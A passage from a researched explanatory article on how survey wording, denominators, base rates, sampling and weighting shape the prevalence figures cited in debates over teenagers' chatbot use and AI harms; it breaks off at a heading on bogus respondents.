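# How reliable are the prevalence figures used in debates over AI harms

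## What a prevalence figure claims

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some condition or experience within a stated period. Public health researchers use it to describe how common a disease is, and people who argue about the effects of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now use it to describe how many teenagers confide in a chatbot or how many users talk to one about suicide. Some of these figures are used to argue for new laws. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a press release from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media, announced one such figure along with the organisation's support for legislation to ban the products for minors.

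The figure in that release was 72%. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, reached it by asking 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 how often they interact with AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or character. General chatbots such as ChatGPT counted if teenagers used them that way. Seven months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* that 12% of teenagers in the same age range had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates that about one person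 in 10,000 each year develops delusions or similar symptoms in connection with chatbot use.

A ranking of these four numbers would mean very little because they measure different things. Robb and Mann counted teenagers who said they had done something at least once in their lives. The Pew researchers counted teenagers who said they had ever done something narrower. OpenAI counted users whose messages its software flagged within a single week. The blogger counted people whom readers knew and believed to have become psychotic.

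### The parts of the claim

*What is Prevalence?*, a short guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives the basic formula as the number of people in a sample who have a characteristic divided by the total number of people in the sample. To interpret a prevalence figure, readers need to know which population it describes, what counts as a case, what period it covers, and what the denominator is.

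The population matters even when two surveys both seem to be about "kids". Pew's results cover teenagers aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children from March 2026, starts at age 9. It found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds, so the average depends a good deal on the survey's minimum age.

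The definition of a case can matter more. The same survey's headline result is that 86% of children use AI, but it counts the automatic summaries above search results as AI, and 75% had used or interacted with those. For chatbots alone, the share is 67%. Quoting the 86% in an argument about chatbots therefore overstates their use by nineteen percentage points, mostly because it includes children who used search summaries but not chatbots.

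NIMH distinguishes point prevalence (the share of people who have the characteristic at one moment), period prevalence (at any time within a given period, such as the past 12 months) and lifetime prevalence (ever). The 72% is a lifetime figure. OpenAI's 0.15% is a period figure for one week. A yearly figure would be higher, by an amount that depends on how many of the same people are counted from week to week. The blogger's one in 10,000 is an incidence, a count of new cases over a year, rather than a prevalence.

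A percentage also depends on its denominator, the group or total it is taken from. Robb and Mann report that 34% of the 758 teenagers who had used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. That is about 24% of all 1,060 teenagers, so a writer who gives the 34% without saying that it covers only users overstates the share of all the teenagers by ten points. In company data, the denominator may be messages instead of people. Alongside its figure of 0.15% of weekly users, OpenAI gives a figure of 0.05% of messages, for which it counts implicit as well as explicit signs of suicidal thinking.

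Even careful publishers sometimes get the base wrong. A chart in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey gives the 67% for chatbots as a share of the 1,032 children who use AI, while the text gives it as a share of all children. The text must be right, because the survey elsewhere puts the number of chatbot users at 823, which is 68% of all 1,204 children and 80% of the 1,032 who use AI.

### From use to attributable harm

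Most of the disagreement over these figures is about how far a given percentage is from measuring actual damage. A figure may measure any of five things, listed here from furthest to closest. Ever-use means a person has tried an AI system, and regular use means they keep using it. Exposure means they encountered something that could hurt them. Harm means they ended up worse off. Attributable harm is the part of that harm that would not have happened without the AI system.

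Of every 100 American children aged 9 to 17, 86 have used some kind of AI and 52 use it at least weekly, according to Common Sense Media's 2026 survey. To measure exposure, the interviewers asked those who had used chatbots whether one had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Of those chatbot users, 17% said yes, which is 11 or 12 of the original 100 children.

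The published figures do not show how many children were harmed. The published follow-up to the question about seeing something unsuitable was whether the child told a trusted adult (33% did, 53% did not), and neither answer shows whether the experience hurt anyone. The closest measure of harm is loneliness, which is a different matter from seeing something unsuitable. Of the 24 children in the hundred who use AI daily, 54% feel lonely at least some of the time, so 13 of the hundred are both daily users and lonely.

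The survey does not show how many of those 13 are lonely because of AI. Among children who use AI less than once a month or never, 33% are lonely. If the daily users would have been lonely at that same rate without AI, about eight of the 13 would be lonely anyway and AI would account for the other five. If lonely children simply turn to AI more, AI accounts for none. Common Sense Media says a single survey cannot settle which causes which. Zero and five are not firm limits either, since AI might relieve loneliness in some children and deepen it in others. Still, the figure from this one survey could be 86 or something like zero to five, depending on which step a speaker has in mind.

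Researchers on child internet safety met this problem long before chatbots. Livingstone (2013), in *Online risk, harm and vulnerability*, compared the usual surveys of "online risk" to road safety statistics that record only how many children cross the road. Officials count road accidents, but internet researchers mostly counted encounters that might or might not end badly, which Livingstone calls "the risk of the risk". The EU Kids Online survey of 2010, which covered 25 countries, also asked children how they had felt. Fourteen percent of 9- to 16-year-olds online had seen sexual images there in the past year. One in three of those (roughly 5% of all the children online) said the experience bothered them, and half of the bothered group (a little over 2% of all the children online) were fairly or very upset.

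Later data suggest that harm can't be estimated by multiplying exposure by a fixed ratio. A London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2020) summarised a survey of 25,101 children in 19 countries in which German children reported more risks than Slovak children but no more upset, while in Estonia and Spain even a few risks went with more upset. A low figure for self-reported upset also doesn't prove that there is little harm. Livingstone concedes that children may be poor judges of harm that takes years to show, and Robb and Mann make a similar point about teenagers who come to regard disturbing conversations as normal.

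The last step, attribution, is the hardest, and the estimate of AI psychosis shows why. The blogger asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. On the assumption that each had about 150 people close to them, that makes 77 cases among 623,400 people, or one in roughly 8,000, which the blogger rounded to one in 10,000 a year. Sixty of the cases came with a usable description of something like psychosis:

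- 19 people had a psychotic illness already
- 19 had other major risk factors
- 16 had picked up strange ideas without becoming clearly psychotic
- 6 had no known risk factor and were now fully psychotic

Counting only those six lowers the estimate to one in 100,000. Astral Codex Ten presents both numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, which seems appropriate for a survey that asked one blog's readers about their friends.

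Even the stricter number does not measure the harm attributable to chatbots. A chatbot may trigger an episode in someone with bipolar disorder who would not otherwise have had one, and the strict count leaves that person out. One of the six it includes might have fallen ill that year without using a chatbot. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with similar people who did not use one, which case reports lack. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the case evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

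### Five ways to produce a figure

How far along these steps a figure can reach depends on how the data were collected. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural evidence, which records what people or models do, from self-report, in which people describe their own behaviour or experience. It also distinguishes studies of people using a system from studies of the system alone. Surveys provide self-report about people, while test prompts provide behavioural evidence about the chatbot but not about its users.

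| Method | What it observes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | What people remember and are willing to report | What they actually did; people who never answer |
| Tipline or incident count | Cases that somebody noticed and reported | Unreported cases; the size of the population behind them |
| Test prompts | How a system responds to messages that testers write | How often real users send such messages, and what happens to them afterwards |
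| Company logs | What users type and receive on one service | Life outside the chat; use of other services |
| Independent telemetry (automatic records that outside researchers collect from volunteers' devices) | Which apps and sites people open and for how long, sometimes what they type | People who refuse tracking; other devices; what the use meant to the person |

Tiplines and incident lists lack a denominator. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of the psychiatric literature, includes 36 cases from media reports, some of them suicides. These cases cannot be converted to a percentage because nobody knows how many people used chatbots in a similar way and came to no harm, or came to harm that no journalist heard about.

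With test prompts the missing piece is the user. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media had tested OpenAI's product for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas. That is evidence that the failures can happen. It gives no share of teenagers who run into them. Companies blur the same line in the other direction: in 111 documents from six AI developers, Balayn and colleagues found more information about what people could do with the systems than about what people do with them. They also found claims that reached well beyond the samples underneath. (Three of the five authors work for Microsoft, one of the six developers.)

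### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Every method has to sort people or messages into cases and non-cases, and each makes mistakes. The sorter may be a survey question, a doctor, or a classifier, which is a program that assigns messages or conversations to categories. Three measures describe its mistakes. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of real cases that the sorter detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. Precision is the share of flagged people or messages that are real cases.

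OpenAI's post explains the difficulty with a medical comparison: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With numbers filled in for a million people, and a test that has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it looks like this:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 99 | 9,999 |
| Test does not flag the person | 1 | 989,901 |

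The left column shows sensitivity, the share of sick people the test flags, which is 99 of 100. The right column shows specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, which is 989,901 of 999,900. The top row shows precision, the share of flagged people who are sick, which is only 99 of 10,098, or about 1%. Someone who used the number of flagged people as the number of sick people would report that about 1% of the whole population is sick, a hundred times the true prevalence.

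If the same test were given to a million people, half of them sick, 99% of those it flagged would have the disease. Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the group being tested, as well as on the test itself. A claim that a classifier or questionnaire is "99% accurate" is therefore of little use until we know roughly how rare the condition is, which is usually what the prevalence figure was meant to measure.

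### Sampling error

Publishers nearly always report a different kind of error, sampling error, which arises because another sample drawn in the same way would have given a slightly different result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 72% and 1,060 people, the square root is about 0.0138, so the margin is plus or minus 2.7 percentage points.

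Robb and Mann report a wider overall margin, 4.2 points. Their sample was not a simple random one, and weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, reduces precision. Statisticians call this loss the design effect. Overall margins normally refer to a result of 50%, for which the simple formula gives 3.0 points. By this reckoning, the 1,060 interviews are about as precise as 545 from a simple random sample, and the margin for the 72% would be about 3.8 points.

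The report's methodology notes call sampling error "only one of many potential sources of error", and the others can easily be larger. Robb and Mann suspect that some teenagers had ordinary use of ChatGPT in mind when they answered. If this was true of one in ten of those counted as users, correcting for it would lower the 72% figure by seven points. That is nearly twice the margin of sampling error, which doesn't account for misunderstood questions.

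In March 2026 Common Sense Media found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. In October Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported another Common Sense Media survey of almost the same size, which put the share for chatbots and companions together at nearly half. The second figure is lower even though it covers a broader category. If each survey included about 535 children in that age group, simple random sampling would allow a gap of about six points, but this gap is at least eight. The design effect could be large enough to explain the difference, but it is at least as likely that the two surveys asked different questions or reached different children.

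A larger sample reduces sampling error, but slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many interviews. A company that analyses millions of conversations has almost no sampling error. But a larger sample doesn't correct the errors that arise when respondents misread a question or answer untruthfully, a panel misses certain kinds of teenager, or a classifier flags the wrong messages.

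## How question wording changes the number

A survey can go wrong in the wording of its questions. Common Sense Media's spring 2025 survey, the source of the 72% figure for AI companions, is a good example because Robb and Mann published the definition respondents saw, the question behind each chart and the base of each percentage.

### From 72% to 8% in one survey

The definition described AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time, unlike regular assistants, which mainly answer questions or do tasks. The listed uses were chatting about one's day or whatever is on one's mind, talking through feelings, creating a companion with a chosen personality, and role-playing with fictional characters. The examples were Character.AI and Replika, but using ChatGPT or Claude "as companions" could also count. The definition excluded homework helpers,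 image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions.

The definition is carefully worded but hard to apply. Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with an essay and then complains to it about the teacher. The essay help doesn't count but the complaint arguably does, so a teenager who read every word could end up in the 72% because of that one remark, without having misread the definition. Another who only skimmed it could end up there by mistakenly counting the essay help.

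The teenagers then answered the question "How often do you interact with AI companions?" and a series of others. These are the main results, from widest to narrowest:

| What teenagers reported | Share of all 1,060 |
|---|---|
| Have used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Use one a few times a month or more | 52% |
| Use one a few times a week or more | 34% |
| Use or view companions in at least one of five social ways | 33% |
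| – for conversation or social practice | 18% |
| – for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| – for role-playing or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| – as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| – for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

Published accounts disagree about the base of the narrower figures. The Common Sense Media press release gives the 33% as a share of teenagers. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, an Education Week article, gives it as a share of those who have used companions. The press release is right, since the chart in the report covers all 1,060 respondents. If everyone who ticked a social use had used a companion, the 33% of teenagers would be 46% of users. A reader who follows Klein and takes 33% of the 72% who have used companions gets 24% of teenagers, nine points too low.

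Klein also writes that about a third of companion users find their time with the technology more satisfying than time with friends. The survey found that 10% of teenagers rated the conversations as more satisfying and another 21% as about the same. Those percentages are again based on all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion. Only 2% of the teenagers gave no answer, so nearly all of the non-users must have rated conversations they had never had.

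Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week that the 72% was so high that he himself wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT. He added that even if the figure is somewhat inflated, "it's likely still a lot of kids using" companions.

The answers to the question about social uses give a rough idea of the size of the confusion, which neither Robb nor the report estimates. A third of teenagers ticked a social use and another third ticked "none of these", which leaves about 34% who ticked only "as a tool or program" or "other". If all the teenagers who had never used a companion ticked "none of these", the 72% breaks down into 33 points with a social use, 34 points with only a tool or something unspecified, and 5 points with nothing on the list.

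Some of those 34 points may reflect real companion use, since a teenager can banter with a cartoon character for fun and still call it a program. But respondents had just read a description of a digital friend, and "a tool" is a strange name for that, so many of these teenagers probably had ordinary ChatGPT use in mind. Robb's reply still holds, because 33% of American teenagers is a lot of kids, though it is less than half of 72%.

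### Companions, chatbots and AI

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers about chatbots in general. The questionnaire asked whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Pew Research Center, 2025) put the share who do at 64%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 72%. Robb and Mann defined a companion as a chatbot used in a particular way, so companion users should be a subset of chatbot users. Yet the share of companion users was eight points higher than the share of chatbot users, even though it came from a survey taken five months earlier. Given the two margins of error, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points.

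Robb's explanation can't account for this by itself. Even if every teenager who used any chatbot had mistaken it for a companion, the two figures would only be about equal, so something else must have pushed the companion figure up or the chatbot figure down.

One possible explanation for the eight-point gap is the word "ever". "Do you ever use" is a question about present habits, and a teenager who tried a chatbot once last year may well answer no. In the companion survey, the same teenager would have had to choose a frequency, and any answer except "never" counted as use. By that measure 72% of teenagers were users, but 20 of those 72 percentage points came from teenagers who use companions less often than a few times a month. If two in five of them would have answered no to "Do you ever use", the gap disappears.

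Teenagers in the chatbot survey also got the question about use only if they first said they had heard something about AI chatbots. The 5% who had heard nothing count as non-users, though some may have talked to an AI character inside a social media app without knowing it was called a chatbot. Recruitment differed too, since about a third of the companion survey's respondents came from an opt-in panel.

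Two later surveys used broader wording. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, merged the categories in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) and asked about an "AI chatbot or companion" such as ChatGPT or Character AI. Common Sense Media's census, run in March 2026, asked whether children had "ever used" various kinds of AI, including chatbots. All figures in the table below are shares of all teenagers in the age group.

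| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | Any interaction with an AI companion, including ChatGPT as a companion | 72% of ages 13–17 |
| Pew Research Center, September–October 2025 | "Ever use" a chatbot | 64% of ages 13–17 |
| Thorn, November–December 2025 | Having used a chatbot or companion | 73% of ages 13–17 |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | Having ever used a chatbot | 71% of ages 13–15, 77% of ages 16–17 |
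| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | Using or interacting with any type of AI | 89% of ages 13–15, 92% of ages 16–17 |

Teenagers' use of AI probably grew throughout the period covered by the first four rows. Put in date order, the figures show a fall in the summer of 2025 and then a recovery, but this is more likely due to changes in the questions. Wording probably explains some of the rise from 64% to 73% too, since "having used" includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. But the surveys also reached different teenagers, and use of a new product can change a lot in a few months, so nobody can say how many of the nine points are due to wording.

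The last two rows are easier to interpret because the same children answered both questions in the same week. The whole gap between them comes from the census's broad definition of AI, which includes search summaries. The census asked how often children "use or interact with" AI, so a child who looked up a football score and saw an AI summary could count as a user. The gap is 23 points among 9- to 12-year-olds and 15 points among 16- and 17-year-olds, so younger and older children differ less under the broad definition than they do in their use of chatbots.

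### Naming a product or an activity

Surveys can avoid defining a companion by asking about particular products. When Pew Research Center did this, 9% of all teenagers (14% of chatbot users) said they used Character.ai. That figure is much more reliable than the 72%, because a teenager either uses the service or doesn't. But it is too low as an estimate of companion use. The only other products on the list were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, so the survey missed teenagers who confide in Replika and didn't separate those who confide in ChatGPT from the rest of the 59% who use it.

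A question can also name the activity. Pew Research Center (2026) gave teenage chatbot users a list of eight uses and asked for a yes or no to each. Eighteen percent of these users said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 25% for casual conversation. Among all teenagers, including those who don't use chatbots, the shares are 12% and 16%.

At least 16% of teenagers had therefore done one or both of these things, and at most 28%, if no one did both. This range is much closer to the 33% who reported a social use in the companion survey than to that survey's 72% figure. In both surveys, 12% reported use for emotional support, even though one team asked about companions and the other about chatbots. Based on these two surveys, probably between a sixth and a third of American teenagers had used a chatbot socially by 2025. Questions about a concrete activity seem to have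 produced more consistent results across surveys than questions that used the label "AI companion".

In March 2026, 37% of the children who use AI told Common Sense Media they had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems. Adjusting for the share who use AI gives about 35% of all 13- to 15-year-olds and 44% of all 16- and 17-year-olds, roughly three to four times the 12% from the previous autumn.

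Quoting the 12% and the 37% as a trend would be a mistake. Some of the increase may be real growth, but a threefold rise in under six months is hard to believe when overall use of chatbots rose much less. The question behind the 37% asked about "discussing personal problems", which includes asking how to make up with a friend, something few people would call emotional support. It also covered AI in general, including search summaries, so a child who typed a worry into Google might have been counted. And the children chose from a scale of frequencies instead of answering yes or no. The 37% includes 14% who do it less than once a month and only 13% who do it at least weekly. The figures don't show which of these differences mattered most.

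### "You or someone you know"

Some surveys ask about other people as well as the respondent. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights in digital policy, surveyed 1,030 high school students in the summer of 2025. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) report in *Hand in Hand* that 19% said they or a friend had used AI in the past school year to have a romantic relationship. The figure was 42% for using AI as a friend or companion, and also 42% for using it for mental health support.

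When a survey asks teenagers whether they or a friend have been victims of some abuse, a yes can refer to either, and the answers can't be separated afterwards. Including friends can raise the figure a lot. Suppose that 1% of teenagers are victims, that victims are scattered at random, and that each teenager has 30 friends and would know if any of them were a victim. The chance that none of the 30 is a victim is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. So about 26% of teenagers would have a friend who is a victim, although only 1% are victims themselves.

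In general, if a share *p* of people are victims and each person knows about *n* others, the share who know at least one victim is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| True share of victims | 5 acquaintances | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The formula also works backwards. If each student in the CDT survey had five friends and knew everything about them, 19% would answer yes when about 3.5% of students had had a romantic relationship with AI. With ten friends each, the figure would be 1.9%. For companionship, the 42% would correspond to about 9% of students if each had five friends and 5% if each had ten. These are illustrations, not estimates, because friends tend to resemble each other and teenagers keep secrets, which would both make the true shares higher. For comparison, Robb and Mann found that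 8% of teenagers use or view companions for romance or flirting, and 9% use or view them as a friend. Thorn found that 11% of users aged 9 to 17, or about 7% of everyone that age, had used a chatbot for flirty, romantic or sexual conversations.

The wording determines how many people a student's answer can cover. The report uses "a friend of theirs", but CDT's press release uses "someone they know", which could mean several hundred people. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) keeps the clause about other people. Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* (2025) keeps it for romance but drops it for companionship, reporting that 42% of students said they had used AI for that purpose. If the share of students who had done so themselves is near 9%, dropping the clause made the figure more than four times too large.

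Questions about what people have heard count people even further removed from the harm. In the same survey, 12% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI) of someone associated with their school. If every school had 1,000 students and everybody heard about every incident, one victim in every eighth school would be enough to produce the 12%, or about one victim per 8,000 students. The real number could be much higher, since many incidents never become known. A "heard of" figure is a reasonable indication of how many students have to deal with the subject, but it can hardly be used to estimate how many are victims.

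Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, let respondents answer some questions about "people they know" because young people may be reluctant to disclose sexual victimisation. Among the teenagers, 10% said they personally knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake nude, and 6% said they had been a target themselves.

It is hard to reconcile 6% of teenagers saying they were victims with only 10% saying they know one. If 6% were victims and each teenager would know whether any of 30 others had been, 84% would know a victim. For the figure to be only 10%, each teenager would have to know this about fewer than two others, which is possible if victims tell almost no one. But if teenagers do know this about 30 others, the 10% implies that about 0.35% were victims, and most of the 6% gave mistaken or untrue answers. The survey doesn't show which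 explanation is right, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 17.

The share of people who know a victim also depends on how the victims are clustered. If one boy makes images of five girls in his class, the victims share most of their acquaintances. In the example where 1% of people are victims and each respondent knows 30 people, grouping the victims in fives within the same circle lowers the share who know one from 26% to about 6%. So a "know someone" figure can't be converted into a count of victims without knowing how many people respondents know about, how openly victims talk, and how the victims are grouped. The blog survey on AI psychosis at least gave a number for the first of these.

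Even the simple "know someone" figure has two versions. Thorn's press release, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), gives one in eight, while the report gives one in ten. In an interview for PBS's *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images*, Melissa Stroebel, who leads Thorn's research, gave one in eight as the result for the whole sample, which runs up to age 20. The press release seems to have applied that figure to teenagers.

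### Recall periods

Many of these questions ask whether someone has ever used a technology, which is easy to answer but becomes less useful as the technology ages. A teenager who tried an AI companion in 2023 and disliked it will still count as having used one in 2027. If people answer accurately, the "ever used" figure for a given group cannot fall, even while everyone in the group is losing interest.

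Debates are usually more about how often people do something than whether they have ever done it, and this distinction can change the number more than any definition. In the companion survey, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at some time and 13% did so daily. Among companion users, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did: 19% "once or twice", 9% "occasionally" and 6% "frequently". The 6% is the relevant figure for concerns about a steady stream of disturbing messages.

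Laird and colleagues asked about the 2024–25 school year and interviewed students between June and August 2025. A school year is probably easier to remember than "the past 12 months". But a student answering in August had to date events that could be almost a year old and leave out anything from the summer. People forget routine events, which lowers a figure, and remember striking earlier events as having happened during the period, which raises it. Survey researchers call the second error telescoping. Telescoping would probably affect reports of a romance with a chatbot more than forgetting would, and even more so when students were reporting a friend's romance.

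### Leading and double-barrelled questions

A double-barrelled question asks about two things but allows only one answer. For example, Common Sense Media asked about things that weren't okay "or" weren't meant for someone the child's age, and 17% of chatbot users said yes. A 10-year-old who got a plot summary of an adult thriller can truthfully say yes, and so can one who got sexual messages. The report's conclusion describes one in six children as encountering "something inappropriate". The 17% is a fair count of chatbot users who noticed something off, but it doesn't measure how bad it was.

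In answer to a similar question, 24% of users in the companion survey said they had shared personal or private information with a companion. The question gave a real name, a location and secrets as examples, so a user who had typed only a first name could say yes. Robb and Mann then discuss what companies may do with teenagers' intimate thoughts and struggles, which the 24% doesn't measure. Questions from organisations that campaign less have the same weakness. In the chatbot survey, "emotional support or advice" could cover both a crisis and a question about what to wear on a date.

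Leading questions are harder to spot. The companion survey covered the practice of social skills three times, in three different ways:

- Asked why they use companions, with a limit of three reasons, fewer than 10% of users chose practising social skills.
- Asked how they use or view companions, with no limit on answers, 18% of all teenagers ticked conversation or social practice. That is about 25% of users.
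- Asked which skills they had practised with companions and then used in real life, 39% of users ticked at least one.

The last group is the largest, though it should be the smallest, since its members had to both practise a skill and apply it. The question was worded as if every user had practised a skill, and it offered a list of attractive ones, such as giving advice and standing up for yourself. For users who had practised something but never applied it, the only suitable answer was "other". The limit of three reasons probably also lowered the first figure. The leading question made AI look more beneficial, so this kind of error doesn't only favour people who want to show harm.

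Agree-or-disagree statements can also lead respondents, because some people tend to agree with any statement. Common Sense Media's measure of AI dependency used two such statements, one about finding it difficult to start or complete homework without AI and one about sometimes feeling that AI understands them better than most people do, plus a question about how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month. Of the children who use AI, 29% gave a "dependent" answer to at least one of the three items, 12% to at least two and 4% to all three. The report presents the count as descriptive. Describing 29% of young users as dependent on AI means using the loosest of these three thresholds.

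### Testing the wording

Researchers can test how a phrase affects answers by splitting the sample at random, giving each half a different version of the question and comparing the results. Laird and colleagues did this for a question on teachers' use of AI for the plans that American schools write for students with disabilities. Some teachers were asked about "IEPs" (individualized education programs) and others about "IEPs and/or 504 plans", which adds a second type of plan. The results were similar, so the researchers combined them. However, the published figures are based on 275 special education teachers, or about 137 in each half, and with groups that small, only a difference of at least about 12 points could have been distinguished from chance.

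The share of these teachers who used AI for such plans rose from 39% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but the wording of the question also changed. The 2024 version asked whether they had used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform", and the 2025 version asked about AI in general. A footnote gives both wordings, while the text above it says that use has "risen significantly". That is probably true, but the broader term may account for some of the 18-point increase, and without a test we don't know how much.

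Pollsters can also take less expensive precautions against these effects. Pew Research Center shuffled its list of eight chatbot uses so that no item had the advantage of always appearing first. Before the 2026 census, the polling firm SSRS talked through the questionnaire with six children, recruited through friends and families, and then clarified some questions. Such interviews can reveal that a child has misunderstood a word, but six interviews can't show how many children in a national sample will misunderstand it.

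Robb and Mann's methodology notes describe no split test of the companion definition. The survey could simply have shown half of the 1,060 teenagers the line about ChatGPT and Claude and left it out for the other half. This would have required no extra interviews and, allowing for the survey's design effect, would have revealed any difference larger than about eight points.

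## Who answers: panels, weighting and fake respondents

Most surveys about AI draw their respondents from a panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. For a probability panel, the survey company picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites them to join. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, usually online and for rewards. The survey that produced the 72% figure for AI companions combined the two.

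### How panels find people

In the United States, a company building a probability panel usually starts with the postal service's list of home addresses. It draws addresses at random and invites the households by mail to join. Nobody can join without an invitation. People who join get occasional surveys, mostly online. According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the company knows each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that the people who live there will join or keep answering.

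Many people who are invited to take a survey don't complete it. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data for Robb and Mann. It runs a probability panel called AmeriSpeak, which it recruits from a list covering about 97% of American households. Of the households that NORC drew, 26.1% joined, 77.8% of those stayed, and 50.5% of the teenagers whom NORC then invited completed the survey. Multiplying these gives a response rate of 10.3%. A low response rate biases a result only if the people who drop out differ from the rest in whatever the survey is about, and nobody knows whether teenagers who use chatbots heavily are more or less willing than others to fill in a questionnaire.

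An opt-in panel has no such list. Companies recruit members through adverts on social media and search engines, or through websites that pay for completed surveys. For each survey, they invite their members or buy respondents from a marketplace that pools many panels, and admit people until they have filled quotas for traits such as age and sex. Nobody has a known chance of selection, so the usual formula for sampling error does not apply.

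A survey's invitation can attract an unrepresentative group. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research, under the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". According to the paper, that recruitment title probably attracted people who already knew and cared about AI. Opt-in panels also differ from one another. EMI, a company that sells survey samples, found that 55% of respondents from one panel used ChatGPT, against 26% from another. EMI recommends blending panels as the remedy, so it has a reason to publicise the gap, but the 29-point difference is larger than those at issue in most disputes over AI figures.

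### What weighting can correct

Pollsters calculate weights by comparing the sample with known totals for the population. If girls make up 60% of a sample but 50% of the population, each girl counts as 0.83 of a person (50/60) and each boy as 1.25 (50/40). To match several traits, statisticians often use a procedure called raking. They adjust the weights to match the population on age, then on sex. Adjusting for sex slightly upsets the match on age, so they repeat the steps until the sample matches on every trait. For the companion survey, NORC raked on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, and parents' education, using totals from a US government survey.

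Weighting works well for those traits and anything closely tied to them. It can't correct for a trait that the survey doesn't measure, such as being online all day. For example, in a hypothetical population, half the teenagers are "younger" and half are "older", and 30% of each age group are online all day. An opt-in survey gets too many older teenagers (80%), and 60% of its respondents in each age group are online all day.

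| Group | Use AI companions | Share of population | Share of sample | Share of sample after weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, online all day | 70% | 15% | 12% | 30% |
| Younger, others | 30% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Older, online all day | 90% | 15% | 48% | 30% |
| Older, others | 50% | 35% | 32% | 20% |
| **Resulting figure for companion use** | | **52%** | **70%** | **64%** |

Companion use is 70% in the unweighted sample. Weighting by age lowers the estimate to 64%, but the true figure is 52%. The weighted sample matches official statistics on age, yet it still contains twice as many teenagers who are online all day as it should. To fix this, the pollster would have to ask about time online and know from a better source that the true share of teenagers online all day is 30%. Good population totals for behavior like this are much harder to find than totals for age and sex.

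In this example, weighting removes a third of the error. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) found a similar share in real surveys, where adjustment removed about 30% of the bias, and concluded that the choice of traits mattered more than the statistical method. It also found that, with one set of weights, going from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents narrowed the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3 points.

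In an earlier Pew Research Center comparison of nine opt-in samples, the one with the lowest average bias used weights based partly on how often people go online. YouGov, the polling company that supplied that sample, makes the fair point that matching a few demographic traits doesn't remove selection bias from probability samples either.

### Bogus respondents

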